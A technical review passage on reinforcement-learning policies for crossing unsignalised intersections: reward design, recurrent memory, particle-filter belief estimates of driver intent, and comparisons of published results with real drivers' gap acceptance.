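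In 2020, Hoel and colleagues used a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, with no explicit penalty for time. Delay still reduced the value of a success because of the discount factor of 0.99. If the discount applies at each of the four decisions per second, a success five seconds later is worth about 18 percent less, so crossing now would be better than waiting five seconds for a certain success only if the collision risk is below about 9 percent. They also left timeouts out of the training data, so the network learned as if it could wait forever. Crossing would be better than never crossing, which earns nothing, at any collision risk below 50 percent.

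In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) made the same kind of calculation for nine published reward functions, comparing a drive with leaving the car parked. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a drive that ended in a crash halfway than to staying parked. Even the strictest would have scored driving above staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

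Making the collision penalty much larger can prevent learning. An untrained policy crashes often, and if every crash brings an extremely large penalty, the policy may settle on never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. Tram gives another reason to keep reward values small, since large ones lead to large Q-values and can make training unstable.

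Some designers penalize collisions heavily. *Simulating Autonomous Driving in Massive Mixed Urban Traffic* (2020) describes a planner that chooses its actions by looking ahead. Its collision penalty is 3,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in m/s, or about 300,000 at 10 m/s. The penalty is 1 for each step at a standstill and 0.1 for each deceleration. At 10 m/s, the planner should therefore risk a collision to avoid a hundred steps at a standstill only if the chance of collision is below about 0.03 percent.

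A designer can also leave the reward alone and change how the policy uses it. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* describes a network that estimates the whole range of possible rewards for each action, so the policy can choose the action with the best average over its worst outcomes. With the illustrative values and a 5 percent collision risk, crossing earns 0.66 on average, slightly more than waiting. One in six of the worst 30 percent of outcomes is a collision, so the average over those outcomes is only 0.33, and a policy that uses this average waits. The highest collision risk at which the policy still crosses drops from 7 to about 2 percent. In tests at intersections with a blocked view, this method could lower risk by taking more time.

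None of these limits accounts for near misses. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward that penalizes only collisions gives a near-collision the same score as safer driving. In the encounter, crossing 0.4 seconds ahead of the steady cautious driver would count as a complete success, although that car was less than 4 metres from the zone when the ego vehicle left it. One remedy in the review is a continuous penalty based on the distance to the nearest vehicle. Tram and colleagues (2019) mention a simpler one, in which the simulator draws a safety boundary around each car and counts any overlap as a failure.

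### When several cars arrive in a line

When several cars share a lane, the driver at the front matters most. Suppose a second car follows 24 metres behind the first, also at 12 m/s. If the first driver gives way, the second has to stop too. The ego vehicle can then cross without knowing the second driver's type, as long as nobody overtakes.

If the first driver takes way, the time the ego vehicle has to cross depends on the second driver's type. The first car leaves the conflict zone at 5.5 seconds, and a second take-way driver reaches it at 7.0 seconds. If the ego vehicle has slowed to 8 m/s, it would occupy the zone from 6.0 to 6.75 seconds and just fit between them. If the second driver gives way instead, the ego vehicle has much more time.

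A longer line of cars is therefore more likely to include a driver who will stop. With the 2020 proportions, and each driver's type drawn independently, the chance that at least one driver in a line of four will stop is 68 percent. The ego vehicle may have to let one or more cars pass first, and in the 2020 intersections with traffic from both directions, it needs a gap in both lanes at once.

A line of cars also makes it harder to tell what the drivers behind intend, because a driver who brakes may only be responding to the car in front. This is most dangerous behind a cautious driver. A take-way driver who follows one has to slow down too, so both cars can appear to be yielding. When the cautious driver speeds up and clears the intersection, the take-way driver also accelerates, and a policy that treated the earlier braking as yielding may send the ego vehicle into the take-way driver's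 path.

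## Can a policy learn to cross without being told the types?

In 2018, Tram and colleagues trained a policy that observed how other cars moved but received no information about driver types and no forecast of what those cars would do. It crossed successfully in 98 percent of test episodes, compared with 87.5 percent for a version without memory of earlier observations.

### Observations, actions and rewards

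The policy observes the four numbers for each car described earlier (speed, acceleration and two distances), as well as the acceleration that each available action would give the ego vehicle, so it can take comfort into account. With four other cars, this makes 26 numbers, which the program scales to between −1 and 1. If fewer cars are present, it fills the empty places with −1.

Tram and colleagues call the policy's six actions (keep the set speed, stop, or keep a distance from one of four cars) short-term goals. A DQN can only choose from a fixed list of actions, and in many driving studies these are accelerations. Tram explains in his thesis that finer control then requires a longer list. With short-term goals, the policy needs only six actions because the controller sets the exact acceleration.

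However, the sliding-mode controller can consider only one car at a time. If the best speed lies between the speeds two goals would produce, the policy has to keep switching between those goals. Tram considers this switching a heavy burden on the network and compares it to pulse-width modulation, which can dim a lamp by turning it on and off very quickly.

The complete reward function is:

| Event | Reward |
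|---|---|
| Crossing after time $\tau$ | $1 - \tau/\tau_m$ |
| Collision | −2 |
| Running out of time | −0.1 |
| Any other step | $-(j/j_{\max})^2\,\Delta\tau/\tau_m$ |
| Choosing to follow a car that is absent | a further −1 |

Here $\tau_m$ is the time limit, $\Delta\tau$ is the length of a step and $j$ is the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A car that drove at maximum jerk for a whole episode would lose 1 point in total. The penalty for following an absent car is half that for a collision, and the policy quickly learned to avoid it. In their 2019 study, Tram and colleagues dropped this penalty and blocked the impossible choices directly, so the policy no longer had to try them during training.

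### Shared weights for the other cars

The observations of each of the other four cars first pass through a small two-layer network, with the same weights for every car. What the policy learns about a braking car listed first therefore also applies to one listed fourth, so it doesn't have to learn the same thing separately for each position.

A third layer combines the four results with those from the ego vehicle's own observations. This layer has different weights for each place on the list, because the policy must distinguish between the cars to choose an action such as "keep a distance from car 3". Only the first two layers are strictly unaffected by the order of the cars, although Tram describes the design as a whole this way. The network still has to learn the rest from examples. Even so, training converged much faster with shared weights.

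### What memory adds to a single observation

The last layer before the Q-values is a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step, learned gates determine which old information to discard and which new information to store. The Q-values therefore depend on earlier observations as well as the current one.

This design comes from *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015), which put an LSTM layer into a DQN that played Atari games. A single screen of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and the network could infer the movement from a series of screens. At an intersection, the policy already observes speed and acceleration, but not the driver's intention.

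Suppose a car is 25 metres from its stop line and travelling at a steady 6 m/s. With the sliding-mode constants used earlier, a give-way driver whose set speed is 6 m/s would not start braking until 20 metres from the line, so the driver could be any of the three types. Now suppose the policy has stored the car's recent speed, which was 12 m/s. If there is no car ahead, a take-way driver would not have slowed down, and a give-way driver who had started at 12 m/s would still be braking. Only a cautious driver fits both speeds, so the policy can predict that the car will keep coming.

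Memory doesn't help a policy tell two driver types apart if they have behaved identically so far. In the earlier encounter, the cautious driver braked exactly like the give-way driver for the first two seconds, so a policy could not distinguish them during that time.

The training method also limits what the policy can learn to remember. Tram and colleagues trained the LSTM on sequences of four observations, using the first three only to build up the hidden state. Each sequence starts with an empty memory, so its first Q-values are based on almost no history, and learning from them could make the network less accurate. They took this method from *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lample and Chaplot, 2016), which describes training a program to play the shooting game Doom.

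The 2018 paper doesn't give the time between observations. At the 2020 study's rate of four per second, four observations would span only 0.75 seconds. That is long enough to notice that a driver has started or stopped braking, but shorter than the two seconds for which the cautious driver slows. Hausknecht and Stone explain that a network has more difficulty learning patterns longer than its training sequences, though they also cite evidence that an LSTM can apply what it has learned to longer sequences.

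### Does the memory contain an estimate of the type?

A network with memory could in principle do something close to the belief update described earlier without being programmed to. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested this idea on problems where they could calculate or closely approximate the correct belief. They measured how much information a trained network's hidden state contained about that belief.

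One of their problems was a maze in which the program learns at the start whether the treasure is up or down, and must remember this while walking along a corridor of 50 or 100 squares. Another was a mountain hike in which the program observes only a rough measure of its altitude. In the version closest to the driving problem, the program also faces one of four directions without knowing which. Like a driver's type, this direction is set at the start of the episode, and the program can infer it only from what happens later.

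In every problem, the hidden state gained information about the belief during training, and networks with more of this information tended to earn higher rewards. In the 50-square maze, identifying the exact situation takes about 6.7 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum reward. When Lambrechts and colleagues added hidden variables irrelevant to the task, the networks gradually lost information about them. This suggests that a crossing policy would track driver types only as far as they affect when to go.

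None of these experiments involved traffic, and the LSTM did worse than several other kinds of recurrent layer. The Gothenburg studies didn't measure what their LSTM stored. In his thesis, Tram first writes that its hidden state "could possibly encapsulate the intention of other cars", and later concludes that it does incorporate estimates of drivers' intentions and that these improved performance. The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, since it comes from how well the policy drives. (His later experiments estimate each driver's type explicitly.)

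### Fewer collisions, far less waiting

Tram and colleagues count a crossing as a success only if the ego vehicle reaches the far side without a collision and within the time limit. After every 300 training episodes, they tested the policy on 300 more, without random actions. They also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed:

| Version | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
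| Complete | 98% | 0.85% | 1.15% |
| Without memory | 87.5% | 1.75% | 10.75% |
| Without experience replay | 53% | 42% | 5% |
| Without dropout | 58% | 38% | 4% |

The timeouts are calculated from the other two columns. The last two rows describe the best policy that each version produced. Their collision rates are calculated from the proportion of failures that were collisions, which was about 90 percent in both cases.

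Memory helped mainly by reducing timeouts, although Tram and colleagues emphasize that it halved the collision rate. Success rose by 10.5 percentage points, of which 9.6 came from fewer timeouts and only 0.9 from fewer collisions. The difference in timeouts is also more certain, because the two collision rates correspond to only about three and five crashes in 300 test episodes. The policy without memory was already fairly good at avoiding other cars, but it often failed to cross in time.

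One explanation is that the policy could not tell the types apart. If it can't distinguish situations where crossing is safe from those where crossing ends in a crash, it has to choose the same action in both. Since the reward is −2 for a collision and only −0.1 for running out of time, that action will often be to wait.

Memory may also have helped for a reason that has little to do with recognizing types. The observation doesn't include the time, so a policy without memory can't distinguish the first second of a wait from the twentieth. In the deadlocks mentioned earlier, where the ego vehicle and a give-way driver each wait for the other to cross, every new observation looks the same. A policy with memory could detect that nothing has changed for several steps and set off. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from this rather than from recognizing types.

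The 2018 result also doesn't show that an LSTM is necessary. The version without memory received only the current observation, and a fairer comparison would have given it the last four observations at once. Hausknecht and Stone made that kind of comparison on Atari games and found no systematic advantage for the LSTM when both networks had the same history. The 2018 result is therefore evidence that past observations are useful, however the network receives them.

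Removing memory mainly added timeouts, whereas removing either of the other two parts mainly added collisions. Dropout temporarily disables randomly chosen neurons during training and is meant to stop the network from relying too heavily on a few of them. Training also took much longer without dropout.

### Two sets of figures for one method

The abstract of the 2018 paper describes the policy as "avoiding collision with other vehicles 98% of the time". Under the definition used in the results, 98 percent is the success rate, and the policy avoided collisions in 99.15 percent of episodes. Its collision rate was therefore 0.85 percent, less than half the 2 percent implied by the abstract.

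In his thesis, however, Tram reports a success rate of 96.1 percent for the same method, with 2.8 percent collisions and 1.1 percent timeouts. The success rate matches that in the 2019 study, which used the method as a benchmark. Timeouts hardly changed from 2018, so almost all of the drop in success came from collisions, which more than tripled. Tram doesn't explain the difference. The 2019 study used a different reward function, and its cars started at up to 30 m/s, either of which could have affected the result.

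The thesis also reports that policies with memory succeeded in three out of four attempts where policies without it failed. If 12.5 percent of attempts failed without memory, at least 3.1 percent would also have failed with it. That is compatible with a success rate of 96.1 percent but not with 98 percent.

### Adding a planner

In 2019, Tram and colleagues kept the DQN and its LSTM but replaced the ego vehicle's sliding-mode controller with model predictive control. This method plans the car's motion a short way ahead, carries out the first step of the plan, then plans again from the new situation. Their planner looked about 3.3 seconds ahead, in 100 steps of a thirtieth of a second. It searched for the motion that stayed closest to the target speed with the least acceleration and jerk, while keeping out of the way of other cars.

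For every car that will cross its path, the ego vehicle must be either past the conflict zone or still short of it while the other car is inside. With four cars, this gives up to 16 combinations of "before" and "after", and working out the best motion for each would take a lot of computation. The policy's action settles the choice. If $p$ is the ego vehicle's position along its path, $p_{\text{cross}}$ the crossing point and $\Delta$ a safety margin, then at every moment when another car is due to be in the zone, the plan must satisfy

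$$p \ge p_{\text{cross}} + \Delta \;\;\text{(take way)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \le p_{\text{cross}} - \Delta \;\;\text{(give way)}$$

If the action is to follow a particular car, the planner applies a mixture of these conditions, so the ego vehicle can pass ahead of some cars and behind others. The sliding-mode controller could not do this.

The results were as follows, with the timeouts again calculated from the other columns:

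| Controller | Crossing points | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding mode | 1 | 96.1% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Model predictive control | 1 | 97.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Sliding mode | 2 | 90.9% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Model predictive control | 2 | 95.2% | 3.6% | 1.2% |

The planner reduced collisions by 57 percent in both settings, while timeouts rose slightly. The ego vehicle collided in 2.8 percent of episodes with one crossing point and 8.3 percent with two. Two separate crossings with a 2.8 percent risk at each would have led to collisions in 5.5 percent of episodes. When the points are only 4 metres apart, the car has no room to wait between them and needs a gap in both streams of traffic at once.

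### Why a crude forecast still helps

The planner predicts when the other cars will be in the conflict zone by assuming that they all keep their current speed. This assumption is wrong for any driver who is braking, and Tram and colleagues themselves call the method very primitive.

The earlier encounter shows how much the error matters. At 2.5 seconds, the ego vehicle has its last chance to stop comfortably. If it keeps going, it will occupy the zone from 5.0 to 5.6 seconds.

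| Driver | Forecast arrival | Actual arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Take way | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Give way | 6.3 s | never |
| Cautious, holds its speed | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Cautious, speeds up again | 5.65 s | 5.3 s |

The forecast is correct for the take-way driver, who is the most obvious danger. For the give-way driver, it errs on the safe side, since the car never enters the zone. Only the cautious driver who speeds up again arrives earlier than forecast, and in this case the plan would fail to predict a collision. But the planner keeps updating its forecast. Half a second later, it would predict this driver's arrival at 5.4 seconds, and the ego vehicle could still stop by braking at 2.5 m/s².

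The planner also speeds up training, which converged after about 10,000 episodes instead of 40,000. If the policy chooses an action for which no safe plan exists, such as taking way when another car is certain to arrive first, it receives a penalty immediately, so it doesn't have to learn over many updates which earlier decision caused a crash.

This penalty is only one part of the reward, so the DQN can learn from experience when to disregard the forecast. For example, the planner may find no safe way to go ahead of a car that is in fact about to stop. If going ahead usually turns out well in such situations, its Q-value rises despite the penalty. The 2019 study introduced the new controller and the early penalty together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

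### When one observation is enough

In their 2020 study, Hoel and colleagues acknowledged that the drivers' intentions were hidden and that a policy could deal with this by using its last few observations. They wrote that for their scenarios "it proved sufficient to simply use the last observation."

Their drivers' types were easier to infer. Desired speeds ranged only from 8 to 12 m/s, and every driver either stopped or continued, whatever the ego vehicle did. The drivers also followed the IDM, which makes them brake early. With the example constants used earlier, a stopping driver travelling at its desired speed is already braking 55 metres from the line, at 0.4 m/s² if that speed is 8 m/s and at 1.5 m/s² if it is 12 m/s. A driver that will continue has zero acceleration at its desired speed on a clear road. The policy observes acceleration, so a single observation often reveals the type.

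Acceleration can't be the whole explanation, because the 2018 policy also observed it and still did much better with memory. But in the 2018 simulator, it was harder to predict what a driver would do next from its behavior at one moment than in the 2020 simulator. A cautious driver braked and then kept going, and a give-way driver stopped and later set off again. The 2020 simulator had no cautious drivers, and a driver that had begun to stop for the intersection did not reverse that decision. The ego vehicle could therefore pass in front of a stationary car without knowing how long it had been there.

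Hoel and colleagues were mainly studying how to detect when a policy's choices are unreliable, and they did not report a comparison with a version that had memory. Their standard DQN had some collisions in testing, and memory might have prevented some of them.

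## Does estimating each driver's type reduce collisions?

The policies described so far received no estimate of the other drivers' types. In the belief-state study in his thesis, Tram estimated the types explicitly and compared four ways of giving the estimate to a DQN. The safest of the four collided in 1.35 percent of test episodes, compared with 1.05 percent for a policy given the true types. The worst collided in 12.15 percent, so the benefit depends heavily on how the policy uses the estimate.

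### The particle filter

Tram's estimates come from a particle filter, which represents a belief as a large set of guesses called particles. Each particle is a guess at another car's position, speed and type (take way or yield), and has a weight, which is the probability that the guess is right.

At every time step, the program moves each particle forward using the driver model for its type, so yield particles brake and take-way particles keep going. It then applies the belief update described earlier, multiplying each particle's weight by the likelihood of the new measurement and rescaling the weights. Most particle filters also occasionally copy high-weight particles and drop low-weight ones to concentrate computation on plausible guesses.

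For example, suppose a driver was travelling at 12 m/s one second ago and the filter has 100 particles, half of each type. A take-way driver would still be doing 12.0 m/s, while a yielding driver who brakes at 1.2 m/s² would have slowed to 10.8 m/s. The sensor reads 11.1 m/s. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the update looks like this:

| | Take way | Yield |
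|---|---|---|
| Total weight before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predicted speed | 12.0 m/s | 10.8 m/s |
| Difference from the measurement | 0.9 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| Relative likelihood | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Weight × likelihood | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Total weight after | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The probability that the driver will yield is the total weight of the yield particles, which has risen from 50 to 81 percent. Since all particles of one type make the same prediction here, two probabilities would have been enough. Particles are useful when noisy measurements make the guesses differ in position and speed too.

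The result depends strongly on the assumed size of the errors. With a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the probability of yielding would rise to only 59 percent after the same measurement, compared with 99.7 percent for 0.25 m/s. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) used a similar two-type update, with 1 m/s for speeds and 1 metre for positions. Its simulated drivers followed fixed rules and its sensors were perfect, so without this artificial noise a single observation would have identified the driver's type. Real drivers vary more, and if the assumed variation is too small, the estimated probability approaches 0 or 1 too early.

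A filter that assumes fixed types is also slow to detect a driver who switches from yielding to take way, as Tram's cautious driver does after two seconds. By then the filter may give yielding a probability of 99 percent. If each new observation favoured take way as strongly as the earlier one favoured yielding, it would take four to bring that probability below half. Tram's belief-state experiments avoid this problem because they include no cautious drivers.

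### Four ways to use the belief

The baseline for all the comparisons is the oracle, a DQN that Tram trained with the drivers' true types as part of its input. Those types would not be available on a real road, but the oracle shows how well the same kind of policy drives when intentions are known.

QMDP, a method from a 1995 paper by Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, reuses the oracle's Q-values. It calculates them for every state the belief allows and averages them:

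$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{\text{oracle}}(s,a)$$

QMDP-IE also uses the oracle's Q-values but does not average them. It sets the oracle's input to "yield" if the probability of yielding exceeds a threshold, and to "take way" otherwise. With a threshold above 0.5, it therefore treats a driver whose intention is uncertain as dangerous.

These invented Q-values show how the two methods can disagree:

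| Action | If the driver yields | If the driver takes way |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| Wait | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Suppose the probability of yielding is 90 percent. QMDP waits because the average value is 0.76 for waiting and 0.62 for going. QMDP-IE with a threshold of 0.8 uses only the first column and goes. With a threshold of 0.95, it uses the second column and waits.

Waiting scores 0.78 in the first column because the oracle, which knows that the driver will yield, can set off one step later and lose almost nothing. QMDP includes this figure in its average, which in effect assumes that all uncertainty is about to disappear, even though some will probably remain at the next step. With these numbers, QMDP would not set off until the probability of yielding reached 98.8 percent.

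The other two methods train a new network on the belief itself, so they never need the true types. QID adds up the particle weights for each type and gives the network the two totals, which would be 0.19 and 0.81 in the example above. QPF gives the network the whole belief. If a filter used 100 particles, each with a position, a speed, a type and a weight, the network would receive at least 400 numbers for each car.

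### Results with familiar drivers

Tram tested all five policies with drivers who behaved as they had in training:

| Policy | Goal reached | Safe stop | Collision | Deadlock | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84.50% | 14.45% | 1.05% | 0.00% | 15.49 s |
| QMDP-IE | 80.00% | 18.15% | 1.35% | 0.50% | 17.14 s |
| QMDP | 71.95% | 15.05% | 5.70% | 7.30% | 20.56 s |
| QID | 85.60% | 10.40% | 3.70% | 0.30% | 16.64 s |
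| QPF | 63.50% | 21.80% | 12.15% | 2.55% | 16.61 s |

These rates are not comparable with the 0.85 percent from 2018, because here at least one car was always due to arrive at the same time as the ego vehicle.

The percentages are all multiples of 0.05, which would fit 2,000 test episodes per policy. In that case, the oracle had 21 collisions and QMDP-IE had 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gaps between QMDP-IE, QID and QPF are too large for that.

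Tram reports that a policy that ignores intentions was slower and had more collisions, but the table doesn't include that policy. The table also doesn't include a policy with an LSTM, so it doesn't show whether an explicit estimate is better than letting the network learn from past observations.

QMDP chooses each action as if the other driver's type were about to become known. This is consistent with its long crossing times and frequent deadlocks, because waiting looks worthwhile if the type will soon be clear. The same assumption might also explain its collisions. Approaching at full speed looks safe as long as the car could still brake one step later, so QMDP may delay braking until there is little margin for error. QMDP-IE uses the same Q-values, but when the type is uncertain it drives as the oracle would towards a known take-way driver.

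QPF had all of QID's information and more, yet it collided more than three times as often. One likely reason is that its network had to learn from experience how to convert particles into a probability, whereas QID's designers had built that calculation in.

The choice between QMDP-IE and QID depends on how bad a collision is. QID reached the goal in 5.6 percent more of all episodes but collided in 2.35 percent more. If a safe stop and a deadlock both count as zero, QMDP-IE is better whenever a collision costs more than about 2.4 times what a success is worth. Its extra safe stops do not explain its lower collision rate. Among episodes in which the ego vehicle either crossed or collided, 1.7 percent ended in a collision with QMDP-IE and 4.1 percent with QID. (The order reverses when other cars may overtake, which they never did in training.)

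### Choosing the threshold

Tram's tests of thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, mentioned earlier, showed that a higher one makes QMDP-IE safer but slower.

The filter example shows where the extra time comes from. Starting from even odds, the probability passes 0.8 after one observation like the one above, 0.9 after two, 0.95 after three and 0.99 after four. At one observation per second, it would pass 0.95 only after the ego vehicle's last chance to stop comfortably in the earlier encounter, at 2.5 seconds. The vehicle would have to slow down while it waited, which delays it even if the other driver yields.

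In return, a higher threshold means the ego vehicle misjudges drivers less often. If the filter's probabilities are accurate, a driver who barely passes a threshold of 0.5 is almost as likely to take way as to yield, while at a threshold of 0.99 the chance of a mistake is at most 1 in 100.

An engineer can make the policy more cautious by adjusting the threshold, without the retraining that changing the reward function would require. QMDP has no such setting, so Tram's comparison partly reflects the advantage of having one.

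### Collisions that remain when the type is known

The oracle still collided in about 1 of every 95 episodes. Better type estimates could therefore remove at most a small part of QMDP-IE's collisions unless the policy also improved.

A driver's type isn't enough to predict exactly when the car will arrive, since that also depends on its speed and on any car ahead. The oracle's Q-values are also approximations. Xie and Liu's DQN policies had avoidable collisions even though the other cars moved at constant speed and had no hidden intentions.

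The merging study by Bouton and colleagues helps separate the two sources of error, though it is not entirely independent of the belief-state study, on which Bouton and his co-author Kochenderfer later worked with Tram. The ego vehicle had to join a lane of slow traffic with some gaps shorter than 2 metres, so it often needed another driver to make room. Each driver had a cooperation level between 0 and 1. A driver at level 1 gave way if the ego vehicle would reach the merge point first, and one at level 0.5 gave way only if the ego vehicle would get there in less than half the time the driver would take. Drivers at level 0 ignored the ego vehicle.

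A DQN that observed only positions and speeds collided in 2 percent of 1,000 test scenarios. When the researchers added either the true cooperation levels or the filter's estimates to its input, it collided in about 0.6 percent. The estimates worked about as well as the true levels even though the filter treated every driver as either fully cooperative or not cooperative at all.

Bouton and colleagues also tested a planner that searched through possible futures before each action. With the true cooperation levels and an exact copy of the simulator's driver model, it had no collisions, so unavoidable situations alone don't explain the DQN's remaining 0.6 percent collision rate. But the planner was slower and often ran out of time. When it assumed the same cooperation level for every driver, it collided far more often than any DQN policy. Bouton and colleagues suggest that the DQN without type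 information had learned to infer some of the cooperation levels.

### Planning with a belief

A planner can also use a belief without learned Q-values. *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, 2017) tested this at a T-junction without traffic lights. Every quarter of a second, the planner updated its belief about the other cars, simulated up to 2,000 sequences of actions and observations, and chose the acceleration with the best average result.

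The filter estimated a simpler hidden variable than driver type, namely whether each car was moving at constant speed or with constant acceleration. It allowed for a switch between the two at any step, which helps it recover faster when a driver changes behaviour. If the chance of a switch is 5 percent per step, for instance, a 99 percent belief falls to 94 percent before the next measurement arrives. But because the filter describes only a car's current motion, it can't identify a driver who intends to stop but hasn't yet begun to brake.

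The researchers compared the planner with the time-to-collision rule. They set the rule's threshold at 4.5 seconds because that value led to no collisions in a thousand simulations.

| Turn | Method | Collisions | Success | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Planner | 0.0% | 100.0% | 10.65 s |
| Right | Time-to-collision rule | 0.0% | 100.0% | 10.73 s |
| Left | Planner | 0.2% | 99.0% | 10.37 s |
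| Left | Time-to-collision rule | 0.0% | 100.0% | 10.77 s |

At this traffic density, using the belief saved less than half a second and did not make the crossing safer. Its main advantage was in heavier traffic, where the planner completed the right turn up to 6 seconds faster than the rule, still without collisions. The planner also made other cars brake for longer.

The planner's roughly two collisions per thousand left turns may come from errors in its driver model. The simulated cars followed the IDM, but the planner predicted their motion with the two simpler models, and its predictions were off by an average of 2.15 metres after 2.5 seconds. Bouton and colleagues created this mismatch deliberately, because no planner in the real world has an exact model of other drivers.

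### Learning to recognize drivers from their trajectories

A filter needs a model of how each type drives, but a neural network can instead be trained to recognize the types from recorded motion. Ma, Li and colleagues (2020) trained such a network in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*. Their ego vehicle had to turn at a T-intersection, crossing one lane of dense traffic to enter another. Conservative drivers let it in, and aggressive drivers ignored it.

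The only clue to a driver's type was how closely the driver followed the car in front after noticing the ego vehicle. Conservative drivers shortened the gap to between 50 and 80 percent of its original length, and aggressive drivers to between 40 and 70 percent. A gap of 60 percent therefore does not distinguish the two types, and the overlap, from 50 to 70 percent, covers two thirds of each range.

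One network learned to predict the types from labelled examples, while a second learned to drive with the true types as input. In testing, the second network received the first one's predictions instead. Using these predictions raised the success rate by at least 70 percent in relative terms, but the best version completed only about 30 percent of its turns. In most of the other attempts, the ego vehicle waited because the traffic left no safe opening. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that recognizing types helps a car get through the intersection than that it prevents collisions.

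Ma and colleagues also tried sharing part of one network between both tasks, which worked less well. They think the two learning signals interfered with each other.

Labelled driver types are easy to obtain in a simulator but rarely exist for real traffic. In *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021) inferred drivers' traits without labels such as "aggressive". Their network compresses a driver's recorded trajectory into two numbers, then reconstructs the trajectory from them. It uses the same two numbers at every time step of the reconstruction, which encourages it to store whatever stays constant about the driver. The researchers trained it on about two thirds of 696,000 simulated trajectories.

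As a check, a simple classifier predicted each driver's type from the two numbers and was right 98.08 percent of the time. A driving policy given the two numbers had a success rate within 2 percent, on average, of that of an oracle given the true types.

The high accuracy partly reflects how differently Liu and colleagues programmed the conservative and aggressive drivers. Conservative drivers kept gaps of 0.5 to 0.7 metres and had a desired speed of 2.4 m/s, while aggressive drivers kept gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 metres and had a desired speed of 3 m/s. These gap ranges meet only at 0.5 metres, whereas those used by Ma and colleagues overlapped heavily, and all of their drivers had the same desired speed.

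In both simulators, a driver's style also indicated their intention, because the drivers who left more room were always the ones who yielded. This is not the case in Tram's simulator, where style and intention are separate settings.

When Liu and colleagues followed the earlier approach and combined a policy trained on true types with a classifier that was 96 percent accurate, the success rate fell far below the oracle's. The policy treated its input as always correct, so a small classifier error could cause a failed turn. Such errors matter more when conservative drivers, who yield, are rare. If half of all drivers are conservative and the classifier is equally accurate for both types, 4 percent of those it labels conservative are really aggressive. If only a fifth are conservative, the figure is 14 percent.

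QMDP-IE also gives estimated driver types to a policy trained on true ones, yet it did almost as well as the oracle. Its threshold may partly explain the difference, because a high threshold makes dangerous errors rare. Tram's task also left more room for error, because the ego vehicle could stop and let the traffic pass, whereas the ego vehicle in the T-intersection had to find a conservative driver and cut in front.

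Later planners model a driver's style and intention separately. *Hi-Drive* (2024) uses a different driver model for each intention and sets that model's parameters to represent style, and its filter tracks the probabilities of both. It can therefore represent a fast driver who means to stop, which is impossible on a single scale from conservative to aggressive.

QMDP remains in use because it is fast. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) describes a planner that samples possible futures for the surrounding traffic and evaluates them in parallel with the QMDP approximation, which lets it plan in real time. The approximation still gives no value to the information an action would provide, because it assumes the uncertainty will soon vanish.

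*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a planner that keeps a probability for each of the other driver's possible intents and chooses some of its actions to tell those intents apart. At an intersection, a car might edge forward to see whether the other driver brakes. Edging forward would reveal nothing in Hoel and colleagues' 2020 simulator, because its drivers stop or continue regardless of what the ego vehicle does.

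## How closely do the three types match real drivers?

The three types rest on four assumptions: that a driver approaches with one fixed intention, that the ego vehicle cannot change that intention, that the intention soon shows in the car's speed, and that three kinds of driver are enough. Experiments and recordings of real traffic give reasons to doubt all four, especially the second.

### Which gaps drivers accept

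Traffic engineers usually describe a driver's choice at an intersection by the gap in traffic that the driver will accept. The shortest acceptable gap is called the critical gap. According to *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), the critical gap in conventional models of stop-controlled intersections is about 6 seconds for crossing the main road and about 4 seconds for merging into its traffic.

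In these terms, "take way" and "give way" describe a decision rather than a driver. For example, a driver with a critical gap of 6 seconds might be waiting at a stop line while the ego vehicle approaches at 10 m/s. The driver crosses if the ego vehicle is 70 metres away, because it will take 7 seconds to arrive, but waits if it is 50 metres away, which leaves only 5 seconds. The Gothenburg simulators would need two types to represent this driver.

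Real drivers don't have a sharp threshold either. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) had 16 people turn left across oncoming traffic in a driving simulator. Once the driver had stopped at the line, a car appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away, at a constant speed that would bring it to the intersection in 4, 5 or 6 seconds. The drivers went first in 47 percent of 1,878 turns. When the car was 90 metres and 4 seconds away, they went first only 11 times in what must have been about 210 attempts.

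Drivers were more likely to go when they had more time, but also when the approaching car was farther away. They were therefore more willing to turn in front of a car 150 metres away travelling at 30 m/s than one 90 metres away at 18 m/s, although both would arrive in 5 seconds. This matters for the ego vehicle because the faster car needs much more room to stop. The 16 drivers also differed a good deal. Two seemed to decide mostly by distance, while distance had relatively little effect on another.

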